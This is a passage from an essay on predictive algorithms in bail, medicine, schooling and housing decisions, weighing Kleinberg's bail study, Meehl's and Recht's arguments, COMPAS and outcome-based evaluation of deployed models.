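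Another of their examples is bail, where American judges have to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released. Kleinberg and colleagues later compared a model with judges in New York City, although the records didn't include what jailed defendants would have done if released. They relied on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. A model then ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and picks the 10 riskiest, 6 of whom missed court. If the court had also jailed those 10, it would have released 80 people, of whom 12 missed court. That is 3 fewer than under the strict judge, who also released 80, and the comparison uses only defendants whose behaviour the court observed.

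Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges who followed a model could reduce missed court dates without jailing more people, or jail far fewer people without more missed dates. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites predictions of large gains in welfare from using models in bail decisions. These gains come from a simulation that assumes judges would follow the model. The comparison also includes only recorded outcomes. If a strict judge released a mother so that she could look after her children, this would not count in the judge's favor.

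Psychologists have compared statistical and human prediction since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. According to *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), statistical methods have consistently done better than human judgment when both use the same information about patients. This is a serious objection to critics who would return decisions to people.

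In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) argues that statistical rules win Meehl's comparisons "almost by definition". The comparisons require a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Suppose 100 patients have identical files and 70 of them recover. A rule that predicts recovery for everyone is right 70 times. A doctor who knows only what is in the files, and predicts that 70 of the patients will recover and the other 30 won't, is right 58 times on average. To beat the rule, the doctor needs information that isn't in the files.

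Recht's argument partly supports the critics, because the contest starts from the features and target that they question. The result still matters if a patient's treatment depends on whether they will recover, since 70 correct predictions are better than 58. But doctors also make decisions that can't be scored by a single outcome. Recht warns that algorithmic aids can erode expertise and take over judgements that people should make themselves. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism* similarly argues that the psychological studies don't settle whether doctors should have to follow guidelines, because they compared predictions of illness, not choices of treatment.

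Models don't always predict better than people. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables. According to *Psychological AI*, it is no more accurate than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

### Judging a model by what it changes

Liu and colleagues propose judging a deployed model by its effect on outcomes. This fix still uses prediction, but it also changes how an institution decides whether to have a model at all. A school that wants more pupils to graduate would consider its staff, its money and the help it can offer, as well as its predictions, and would count the full cost of building, testing and maintaining a model. If it already knows who is struggling but has too few tutors, it may do better to spend the money on tutors.

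This proposal addresses several of the seven flaws. An experiment that measures graduation rates would show whether good predictions led to good decisions. It would also show whether staff ignored the predictions, as the caseworkers did, which a test of accuracy would miss. But it would not settle whether the state may jail someone because of a predicted crime.

The critics' first premise still holds under Liu and colleagues' proposal too, because an experiment needs a recorded outcome. A school that measures success by its graduation rate would not notice if its advisers raised the rate by steering pupils into easier courses. Interviews with pupils might reveal this, so the proposal would benefit from the qualitative research that Malik recommends.

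### What belongs to function fitting

Liu and colleagues discuss Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang's "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is what an institution would do without a predictive model. Many would use a written rule, such as giving priority to families in certain categories, while others would let staff judge each case. This comparison helps to sort the criticisms, because one that also applies to these alternatives can't come only from function fitting.

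| Criticism | Applies to written rules? | Applies to case-by-case judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| The file omits important facts | Yes | Less, because staff can ask |
| Categories group different people together | Yes | Often |
| People can't challenge a decision | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| There is too little help for everyone who needs it | Yes | Yes |
| The state jails people for what they might do | Yes | Yes |
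| Designers choose a target because it is easy to predict | No | No |
| One recorded outcome stands in for several aims | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Missing facts and crude categories are problems of quantification, a choice that Malik places above prediction, and they affect a census as much as a neural network. Problems with appeals, scarce resources and preventive detention are institutional and legal, though a model can make them worse by applying one mistake to thousands of people.

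The problems specific to function fitting come from its need for a target and a loss. Johnson and Zhang studied how American housing authorities decide who gets help with rent first. The priority categories reflected several aims, including helping people with health problems and favouring those with local ties, and some drew on old ideas about who deserves help. A housing authority that replaced them with a fitted function would have to choose an outcome, such as becoming homeless within a year, and rank families by their predicted risk. It would have to state its aim openly, which many reformers would welcome. But illness would affect a family's place in the queue only to the extent that it helped predict homelessness.
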